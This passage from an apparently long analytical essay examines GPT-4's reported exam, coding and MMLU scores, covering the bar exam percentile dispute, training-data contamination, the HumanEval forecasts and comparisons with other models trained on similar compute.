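GPT-3.5 also ranks lower in these groups, at about the 1st percentile in July and the 2nd among first-time test takers. The rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 therefore shrinks by less than GPT-4's own rank falls, from 80 percentile points to 67 in the July group and 60 in the first-time group. The rise is about 2.4 standard deviations of first-time scores. That would be a huge improvement for a person, but we can't work out from it how much improvement to expect from a given increase in compute.

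Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism soon after Martínez posted a first version of the paper in May 2023. They told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative, because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which they suspected had harmed law students' learning. Neither argument deals with the large share of repeat test takers in February. The abstract of their final paper, published in April 2024, gives GPT-4's score but no percentile. Later papers have adopted the lower figures, including *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which tests other language models on bar exam questions.

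### How reliable is the score itself?

Martínez ran GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam another 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost the same as the original result. GPT-4's score on the written half is less certain. Katz and colleagues put GPT-4's total at 297, one point below OpenAI's figure and 84 points above GPT-3.5's total, and 43 of those 84 points came from the written half.

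Two members of that team, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the written answers by comparing them with good answers from real candidates. Martínez points out that nobody knows what marks those candidates' answers had received. The team also didn't report using an official marking guide or having any training as bar exam graders. They gave the models each essay question one part at a time, which produced more detailed answers than giving them the whole question.

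Katz and colleagues said they marked cautiously, and others who reviewed samples gave equal or higher marks. Still, GPT-4 showed no improvement on the GRE's writing section or the two AP English exams, which is a reason to be wary of a large gain in legal writing. If GPT-4 deserved nine fewer points on the written half of the bar exam, it would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile on that half among July test takers, but it would still pass in most states because its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

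### Fine-tuning and leaked questions

To test how much of GPT-4's exam performance came from fine-tuning rather than its main training, OpenAI gave 28 multiple-choice tests to both the base model and the fine-tuned model. The base model averaged 73.7% and the fine-tuned model 74.0%. Fine-tuning changed some individual scores much more, raising AP Chemistry by 13 points and lowering AP Microeconomics by 13, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out on average.

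GPT-4's ability to answer these questions therefore came mostly from its main training run, as OpenAI concluded. Extra compute could have caused the gain, but so could better data or methods. The comparison left out the bar exam and all written answers. OpenAI also reported no exam scores for a base version of GPT-3.5, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning had raised or lowered the GPT-3.5 scores used as a baseline.

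Another possible explanation is that the questions were in GPT-4's training data. To check, OpenAI searched that data for three random 50-character pieces of each question, ignoring spaces and punctuation. If any piece matched, it counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated each score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two results.

The share of questions that matched text in GPT-4's training data varied from none on the bar exam to 39% on the LSAT and 73% on AP US History. If GPT-4 had memorised answers, it should have done better on the matching questions. On the LSAT it did worse, getting 64% of them right compared with 84% of the others. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature it did better on the matching questions, getting 76% right compared with 60% of the others, but only ten questions had no match. Across all the exams, removing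 the matching questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them.

The check can miss a leaked question if the wording differs slightly, and it can produce false alarms. All three AP English Literature essay questions matched, even though OpenAI took them from the 2022 exam and most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Such questions usually quote published literature, so the training data probably contained the quoted passages and not the questions.

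AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* argued that OpenAI may have tested the model on its training data, a concern that also applies to programming problems. It also argued that exams designed for people are meaningless as tests of language models. Martínez objected more narrowly that people take the bar exam without books, while GPT-4 can draw on a huge body of text from its training, so the comparison probably overstates its ability as a lawyer. That advantage makes its percentiles among human test-takers harder to interpret, but it matters less when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which had the same kind of advantage.

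Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the bar exam result in particular. Katz and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that are sold to candidates, not freely published, and OpenAI found none of them in the training data. The written questions came from the July 2022 exam, ten months after the cutoff for most of that data.

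## Coding: what was predicted and what was not

OpenAI forecast part of GPT-4's coding performance before it finished training the model. Most of those forecasts were accurate, so GPT-4 followed the trend of OpenAI's smaller models, at least on the problems the forecasts covered. GPT-4 scored far above PaLM, by a wider margin than the difference in compute would suggest. But Google had trained PaLM on little code, and differences in training data can produce gaps that large.

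### The scores

HumanEval, the standard coding test of the time, has 164 short Python problems. Each one gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) because public code on GitHub already included solutions to many existing problems.

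The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. More attempts help a great deal. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of k programs includes a correct one is

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) ÷ (n choose k)

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With 20 correct programs out of 200, pass@1 is 10% but pass@10 is 66%.

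GPT-4 scored 67.0% with one attempt per problem. The best earlier system, CodeT, scored 65.8% by having GPT-3.5 write many programs and using automatically generated tests to choose among them. GPT-3.5 alone scored 48.1%.

OpenAI also tested both models on LeetCode, a site with practice problems for job interviews, and Codeforces, which hosts programming contests.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
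| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

Across LeetCode's three levels, GPT-4 solved 33% of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved 12%. On Codeforces, both models ranked below the 5th percentile of human contestants. OpenAI used ten recent contests with about six problems each and gave the models ten attempts per problem. In roughly half of the simulations, the model solved no problems and received a rating of zero, which lowered its average. In its best single contest, GPT-4 reached a rating of about 1300 and GPT-3.5 about 1000.

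As with the exams, two models are too few to establish a trend for LeetCode or Codeforces. HumanEval has scores for many more models, so it is the only one of the three tests an outsider can try to extrapolate from.

### Why PaLM is a poor baseline

In OpenAI's comparison table, the best HumanEval score by another developer's language model without special tuning is PaLM's 26.2%, 41 points below GPT-4's. But only 5% of PaLM's training data was code, according to Google's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. Google considered it remarkable that PaLM performed about as well as OpenAI's Codex, a model specialised in programming, despite training on 50 times less Python.

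Codex shows how much the training data matters. Chen and colleagues took models from the GPT-3 family, which solved almost none of the HumanEval problems, and trained them on another 100 billion tokens of code from GitHub. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, then solved 28.8%. Assuming it had first read 300 billion tokens, like the rest of the GPT-3 family, its total training compute was

6 × (1.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²² FLOP

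That is little more than 1% of PaLM's compute, yet Codex scored slightly higher.

Most of the scores below come from a comparison in *CodeT5+* (2023).

| Model | Description | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Google's general model | 26.2% |
| Codex | early version, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% |
| code-cushman-001 | OpenAI coding model | 33.5% |
| PaLM-Coder | PaLM with further training on code | 36.0% |
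| Codex-S | Codex with further training on correct functions | 37.7% |
| code-davinci-002 | later Codex model | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's general model before GPT-4 | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's general model | 67.0% |

*StarCoder* (2023) identifies code-cushman-001 as the first model behind GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. In a separate run, *MultiPL-E* (2022) measured 45.9% for code-davinci-002, close to the 47.0% in the table. GPT-4 scores about 20 points higher than code-davinci-002 or GPT-3.5, which is half its lead over PaLM.

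A rough extrapolation depends heavily on the baseline. *LLaMA* (2023) lists PaLM's scores as 3.6% with 8 billion parameters, 15.9% with 62 billion and 26.2% with 540 billion. If Google trained all three on about the same amount of text, the score rose by 11 or 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4 used an estimated 8.4 times PaLM's compute, so continuing at that rate gives about 37%. Starting from PaLM-Coder's score instead gives about 47%.

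GPT-4's score is 30 points above the first prediction and 20 above the second. These gaps are weak evidence of a break, because a straight line is probably the wrong shape. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's scores followed an S-shaped curve as the models grew, rising slowly at first and then faster. A straight line through low scores would tend to underestimate a larger model's score.

Extra training on code can also account for a gap of this size. Meta turned its general model Llama 2 into a family of coding models, described in *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023). The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 30.5% on HumanEval. After training on another trillion tokens, mostly code, it scored 53.0%. Further training on Python raised the score to 57.3%, and training to follow instructions raised it to 67.8%, slightly higher than GPT-4's.

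The code and Python stages took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 2% of GPT-4's estimated compute. Together with the instruction training, they raised the score by 37 points, almost as much as the gap between PaLM and GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much code it used for GPT-4, though according to the leaked description, the model was trained on its code four times and on ordinary text twice. Without knowing the amount of code, we can't tell how much of GPT-4's lead over PaLM came from code and how much from scale.

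### How OpenAI predicted the loss

OpenAI's own forecasts avoid this problem because the company compared GPT-4 with smaller models it had trained in the same way. It made the forecasts because it needed methods that worked predictably as models grew, since repeated trial runs at GPT-4's full size would have cost too much.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On OpenAI's chart GPT-4's compute is 1, so the predicted loss is a + c. If the outside estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest of the fitted models used no more than 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total. OpenAI measured the loss on code that it had kept out of the training data.

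Extending a curve across a factor of 10,000 requires an accurate slope. Suppose the true exponent b were −0.05 and OpenAI had estimated −0.055. A forecast extended from the largest of the small models would then put the avoidable part of GPT-4's loss about 5% too low. OpenAI described its actual forecast as highly accurate but gave no numerical error.

Although this was a real forecast, loss on a body of code doesn't directly measure whether a model can write a working program.

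### How OpenAI predicted the pass rate

For that, OpenAI turned to HumanEval and used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI took the logarithm of each pass rate, averaged over a group of problems and fitted

−average of log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

Here α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero if every attempt succeeds and grows as pass rates fall, so it behaves much like a loss. OpenAI averaged over groups of problems because performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

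A smooth curve like this can produce a large rise in the pass rate. Suppose k were 0.2 and a small model had a pass rate of 10% on every problem in a group. Minus the natural logarithm of 0.1 is 2.30. With a thousand times the compute, the formula divides this by about 4, giving 0.58, which corresponds to a pass rate of 56%. A user who saw only those two models might think the larger one had broken a trend, even though both are on the curve.

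OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its chart shows only the third-easiest group, for which the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that the other five forecasts were almost as good, the main exception being that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

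OpenAI left out the hardest problems because its fit used the logarithm of the pass rate. If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, and zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore included only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many attempts. This also excluded the problems where a sudden new ability would be easiest to see, such as one that every small model fails and GPT-4 solves.

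OpenAI predicted important parts of GPT-4's HumanEval performance, but it did not publish a forecast of the overall score, which was 67.0%. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate for a group of problems, which can't be converted into an ordinary average pass rate without knowing how the individual rates vary. OpenAI also did not publish a forecast of how well GPT-4 would work as an agent on longer tasks.

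Outsiders can't rerun either test. OpenAI withheld the absolute compute figures, and its report doesn't give the fitted constants. The loss test also requires OpenAI's private codebase. HumanEval is public, but repeating the HumanEval forecast would also require the small models' pass rates and the list of problems in each group. OpenAI published the forecasts together with the results, so readers have to trust its account of when it made the forecasts.

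### What the forecasts can settle

The forecasts are good evidence against one kind of break, an unexpected change in GPT-4's coding ability between the small training runs and the full-size one. Such a change should have made its results depart from the predicted curves, but they mostly followed them. In the one exception OpenAI singled out, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The forecasts don't show whether OpenAI's models were unusually good for their compute compared with other developers' models. Suppose two companies train models of several sizes, and the first has better data, so its models score 15 points higher at every level of compute. Each company could accurately predict its largest model's score from the scores of its smaller ones. The first company's largest model would still look like a break from the trend to anyone who had fitted a line to the second company's results.

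If OpenAI improved its data or methods between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the small models would have benefited too, so the curve would already include the improvement and GPT-4 would fall on it. Comparing companies would require scores on the same problems for OpenAI's small models and other companies' models of equal compute.

The published charts are almost enough to do this. Readers can use the outside estimate of GPT-4's compute to convert the horizontal axes into FLOP, with an error of about a factor of two. But the scores on the vertical axes come from a private codebase and an unlisted subset of HumanEval problems, so other companies' models have no comparable scores.

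Accurate forecasts within a family of models weren't new either. Chen and colleagues had found in 2021 that Codex's loss on Python code fell smoothly as a power of model size. OpenAI later went further by extending such curves over a much larger gap and committing to the predictions in advance.

### A downward trend that GPT-4 reversed

OpenAI gave one clear example of a task where extrapolating from smaller models would have failed. The task, hindsight neglect, comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. The model gets a description of a bet, including its odds and outcome, and has to judge whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the odds, since a good bet can still lose.

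OpenAI plotted accuracy for three older models (ada, babbage and curie), followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy had fallen as the models became more capable, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

This counts as a trend break on that task, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4 in general. The contest was for tasks on which scores fall as models get larger, and some of those declines were likely to stop or reverse at a larger scale. OpenAI showed only one of the contest's tasks and noted that Jason Wei and colleagues had recently reported a similar reversal. The chart ranks the models without giving their compute, so we can't tell from it whether the reversal came from more compute or from changes in training.

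### Coding problems from before and after the cut-off

As with the exams, GPT-4's coding scores could be too high if test problems leaked into its training data. Coding contests make such contamination unusually easy to check for, because their problems have exact dates. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so the model should have seen few problems published later.

Soon after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He found that it solved all ten easy Codeforces problems he tried from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI Snake Oil, then tried problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September and solved none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the problem's contest, with the round number off by one.

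*Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) found a similar drop. GPT-4 did far worse on Codeforces problems published after September 2021, whatever their difficulty.

Newer problems could simply be harder. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) tested for contamination more directly by checking how often each problem's name appeared on GitHub. It used about 6,700 Codeforces problems from before the cut-off and 1,400 from after it, and controlled for difficulty.

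Among problems published before the cut-off, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of appearances was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. The association disappeared for problems published after the cut-off. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain that change, though Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that some unmeasured factor might. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, the corresponding increase in odds before the cut-off was 47.8%. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 solved any of the roughly 70 puzzles published later.

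Contamination therefore raised GPT-4's scores on old contest problems, but it can't explain its whole lead over GPT-3.5. Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 at every difficulty level on Codeforces problems from both before and after the cut-off. GPT-3.5 had the same cut-off and also did better on older problems that were common on GitHub, but the effect was smaller (2.5% on Codeforces). Some of GPT-4's extra lead on old problems may come from better memorization.

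Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that contamination doesn't undermine OpenAI's own Codeforces ratings, because OpenAI used recent contests. Those ratings were poor, which is consistent with the later tests.

HumanEval is more exposed to contamination, since OpenAI released the problems in 2021, before GPT-4's training cut-off. OpenAI found that 25% of them matched text in the training data. Without those problems, GPT-4's score falls from 67.0% to 65.6%, so it must have solved about 71% of the matching problems, compared with 66% of the others. With only 41 matching problems, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

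OpenAI looked for contamination with the same kind of text matching it used for the exams. This method can miss reworded problems, so the 65.6% is probably closer to an upper limit on GPT-4's uncontaminated score than to an exact correction. Narayanan and Kapoor called the method superficial and recommended measuring how similar two texts are instead, though they admitted that nobody has an objective rule for how similar is too similar.

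The earlier models' scores may have the same problem. *MultiPL-E* warned that OpenAI might have trained code-davinci-002 on HumanEval solutions in Python. But that model scored above 40% on new versions of the test in eight other programming languages, including Java and C++, so memorised Python solutions probably don't explain most of its HumanEval score.

### Retests of HumanEval

Other researchers got much higher HumanEval scores for GPT-4 than OpenAI did. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists both 67% and 82%, along with more than 90% for systems that let GPT-4 revise its work or search among several attempts. Liu, Xia and colleagues measured 88.4% in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). OpenAI tested the base model, so fine-tuning may explain much of the difference, but other researchers may also have used different prompts or versions of the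 model.

GPT-4's scores from OpenAI and from Liu and colleagues differ by 21 points, more than the 19 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's table. An analyst who compared Liu and colleagues' 88.4% with a trend line fitted to older models' base scores would find a large break, but most of it would come from the change in testing.

Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned that HumanEval's tests were too easy to pass. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should have returned a sorted list but could lose the order at the last step, and it still passed every original test. Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT to suggest difficult inputs, then altered those automatically to produce many more. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as the original. Researchers still use it, including in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*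 (2026).

The new checks also revealed mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because its code was missing brackets. Liu and colleagues corrected these solutions before retesting the models.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4's lead | 15.2 points | 12.8 points |

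Under the stricter checks, GPT-4 and ChatGPT each lost about 13% to 14% of their original scores. Many programs from both models that had seemed correct were wrong, but GPT-4 kept most of its lead. The stricter checks can't rule out contamination, because the problems are the same and a model that had memorised a fully correct solution would still pass.

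## GPT-4 beside other models trained with similar compute

GPT-4 scored 4 to 5 points higher on MMLU than the trend for other large models would predict from its training compute. On that trend, another developer would have needed three to four times as much compute to match it. This gap is larger than the usual error in such comparisons, though errors that large do occur. Most of the other models came out later, when training methods were better, so GPT-4's lead looks more impressive. On two harder tests, however, GPT-4 did no better than 2024 models trained with a tenth of its compute.

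### MMLU scores at similar compute

The table lists the scores that developers reported when they gave the model five worked examples and took its direct answer.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 78.5% |
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 78.3% |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 79.6% |
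| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 85.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 83.7% |

GPT-4 has the highest score and came out first, although two of the models used about twice its compute. Leaving out GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2, a straight line through the other five gives

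MMLU ≈ 81.9 + 7.4 × log₁₀(compute ÷ 2.1 × 10²⁵)

All five models are within 1.4 points of this line, and GPT-4 is 4.5 points above it. The line reaches 86.4% at about 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times GPT-4's estimated compute.

The compute figures vary in reliability. Epoch AI rates those for Inflection-2, Nemotron-4 and Llama 3.1 as high-precision, while PaLM 2's is an outside estimate. Gemini Ultra's is the most problematic because Epoch AI derived it partly from benchmark scores. Excluding Gemini Ultra makes the line steeper and reduces GPT-4's lead to 4.0 points, equivalent to the gain from 2.7 times the compute.

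GPT-4's lead over the five-model line depends more on the estimate of its own training compute. The lead would be only 2 points at the high end of Epoch AI's interval and more than 7 at the low end.

The testing method can also change the order. Google advertised a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, which it got by having the model reason through each question many times and combining the answers. GPT-4 scored 87.3% when tested the same way, but it scored higher than Gemini Ultra on the five-example version, the only version with comparable scores for all the models.

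### How closely scores track compute

Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers disclose too little, and it has measured how well this works. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute. To estimate another model's compute, it finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. Because methods improve, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

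To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and tried to recover the figures from their scores.

| Model left out | True compute | Estimate from scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times |

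The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The average also includes a test that left out the whole Llama 3 family. GPT-4's factor of three to four is well above the average error but inside the range. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI combined several benchmarks, while GPT-4's factor comes from one and should be noisier.

The MMLU table omits Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro because Epoch AI inferred their training compute from their benchmark scores, which would make the comparison circular. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's compute.

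Benchmark scores follow training compute much more closely among models from one family. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combined the scores of 77 open models into a few measures of ability. Within each family, compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the main measure. Compute predicted performance much less well across families, because developers got different amounts of ability from the same compute.

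*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures those differences. It relates the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to compute, release period and developer. Even after controlling for all three, it finds that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. If that spread is about even on both sides of the middle, a model can be six times more or less efficient than its developer's norm without being exceptional, so a factor of four is ordinary.

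### Allowing for better methods

Comparing GPT-4 with later models puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because better methods let developers reach the same score with less compute each year. This is usually called algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data. A 2023 model that matches larger models from 2024 does so with older methods.

The allowance depends on the yearly rate of efficiency gains, which researchers disagree about. The most cited estimate comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The paper compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the resulting range, in which efficiency grows by a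 factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year.

Later estimates use other evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) started from the falling cost of running open models and subtracted the part of the decline due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on one capability scale and measured how much compute alone raises a model's position on it. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) tracked the smallest training run that reached each level of ability.

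Two other groups trained their own small models. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed modern design features one at a time and compared how different designs improved with compute. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained each year's typical model design on each year's typical public dataset.

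| Evidence | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Prices of open models | about 3 times |
| MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models, 2022 to 2025 | about 3.5 times |
| 179 models on one capability scale | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Smallest run at each ability level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Small experiments on model design, extrapolated, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times |
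| Small experiments on design and data, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57 times |

The MMLU-Pro figure is a yearly rate, calculated from the total gain of 7.5 times that Mertens and colleagues found between early 2023 and late 2024. Oddly, in their main fit, the whole gain had appeared by the period from October 2023 to June 2024, with none afterwards, which the yearly rate does not show.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher was interested in how quickly other developers match an ability that one has already reached. Catching up can be fast because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, called the teacher. This is known as distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, February 2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The estimate doesn't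 count the teacher's compute, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency.

Scher's numbers also range from 2 times a year at one ability level to 30,000 at another. A commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, caused the high average. When Scher left them out, the average fell from 57 to 44 times a year and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted that the objection was wrong as stated and that 3 times was too low for catching up, but still thought the results were too high because newer models are more likely to have been tuned for benchmarks.

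The statistical estimate in Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this assumption could have made the estimate as much as nine times too fast. The 2025 statistical estimate depends on how much extra compute improves ability, which Ho and colleagues could measure in only three families of Llama models. The first two families imply gains of 4 or 5 times a year, and the third implies 20 times.

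The experiments avoid some of these difficulties but are tiny. Gundlach and colleagues used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extended the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/1,600 of GPT-4's compute. They found that a few changes, especially the move to the Transformer, become more valuable as compute grows. If so, there is no single yearly rate, and a rate measured on small models is weak evidence about GPT-4.

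Ho's best guess in 2026 was that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, including gains from training after the main run. The MMLU comparison uses mostly base models, so a lower rate suits it better. If efficiency improved threefold a year, Llama 3.1 405B, which came out 16 months after GPT-4, had the equivalent of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the standards of March 2023. That is eight times GPT-4's compute, but Llama scored a point lower on MMLU.

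Adjusting all five models in this way and redrawing the line raises GPT-4's lead from 4.5 points to 6.6. The lead is 6.0 points if the assumed rate is 2 times a year, and 7.5 points if it is 10 times a year. GPT-4's MMLU score therefore looks high for its date and compute at any plausible rate, although the adjustment assumes every developer had access to the same improvements.

### DeepSeek-V2 and two harder tests

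DeepSeek-V2 is the best evidence that later developers needed far less compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained it with a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, and it scored 78.5% on MMLU. PaLM 2 had scored almost the same a year earlier with seven times DeepSeek-V2's compute. DeepSeek-V2 is also 6.3 points further above the five-model line than GPT-4 is. A model can evidently score well above that line without a very large training run, at least with 2024 methods.

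GPT-4 has no lead on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which guessing scores 25%. Epoch AI ran this test itself, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and letting every model reason before answering.

| Model | Release | Training compute | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 35% |
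| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 38% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 34% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 42% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 51% |

Above 10²⁴ FLOP, scores on this test rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Nemotron-4 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4 with slightly less compute. At the trend's rate, a gain that size would take five or six times as much compute. That factor is rough because the margin of error on GPT-4's score is about 3 points, but GPT-4 is clearly not above the trend here.

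The pattern is similar on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. GPT-4 solved 21% of them and Llama 3.1 405B solved 45%. Gemma 2 27B, a small Google model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, solved 23%.

Nearly all of these rivals are about a year newer than GPT-4, so its poor results here don't mean it was bad for 2023. Models also seem to have improved faster at mathematics than at general knowledge. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, they found a shared efficiency gain of 11 times instead of 7.5. The two tests do rule out a general advantage large enough to keep GPT-4 level with the models of 2024, and its lead on MMLU was specific to that kind of test.

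### What could explain the MMLU lead

The balance between model size and data would account for only about one point of GPT-4's five-point lead over Nemotron-4. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.836 for Nemotron-4, with its 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens, and 1.830 for GPT-4, based on the leaked figures. On the line that McAleese used to forecast GPT-4's score, that difference in loss corresponds to about one point.

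Better data is a more promising explanation. Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the usual estimates of algorithmic progress mostly measure better data. In the small experiments that Patel and a co-author later ran, improvements in public datasets from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, while improvements in model design matched only 3.7 times. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and careful filtering may help small models more than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. A threefold advantage would account for most of GPT-4's lead, but there is no direct evidence that GPT-4 had one, because OpenAI has not described its data.

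Fine-tuning is the least likely explanation for GPT-4's lead, since OpenAI ran MMLU on the base model. The lead could even be larger than it appears if some of the other models' scores came from fine-tuned versions. Meta reported 87.3% for the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, two points above the base model's score and slightly above GPT-4's.

Some evidence supports mixture-of-experts design as an explanation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other researchers' results that the design is equivalent to about doubling the compute. According to the leak, GPT-4 had this design, whereas Nemotron-4 and Llama 3.1 405B use all their parameters for every token. A twofold benefit would reduce GPT-4's unexplained factor from about four to about two, which is within Epoch AI's average error. DeepSeek-V2 is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 21 billion active parameters. But the design doesn't guarantee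 efficiency. DBRX, another such model from early 2024, used 2.6 times DeepSeek-V2's compute and scored only 30% on GPQA Diamond.

OpenAI may also have had better methods that it kept secret. Mertens and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models used compute about ten times as effectively as those of small developers, compared with about six times for Google and five for Meta. But the estimate for OpenAI is too imprecise to show that it had any advantage, and it relies on outside guesses about the compute used for OpenAI's closed models.

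## Where GPT-4 falls on capability scales built afterwards

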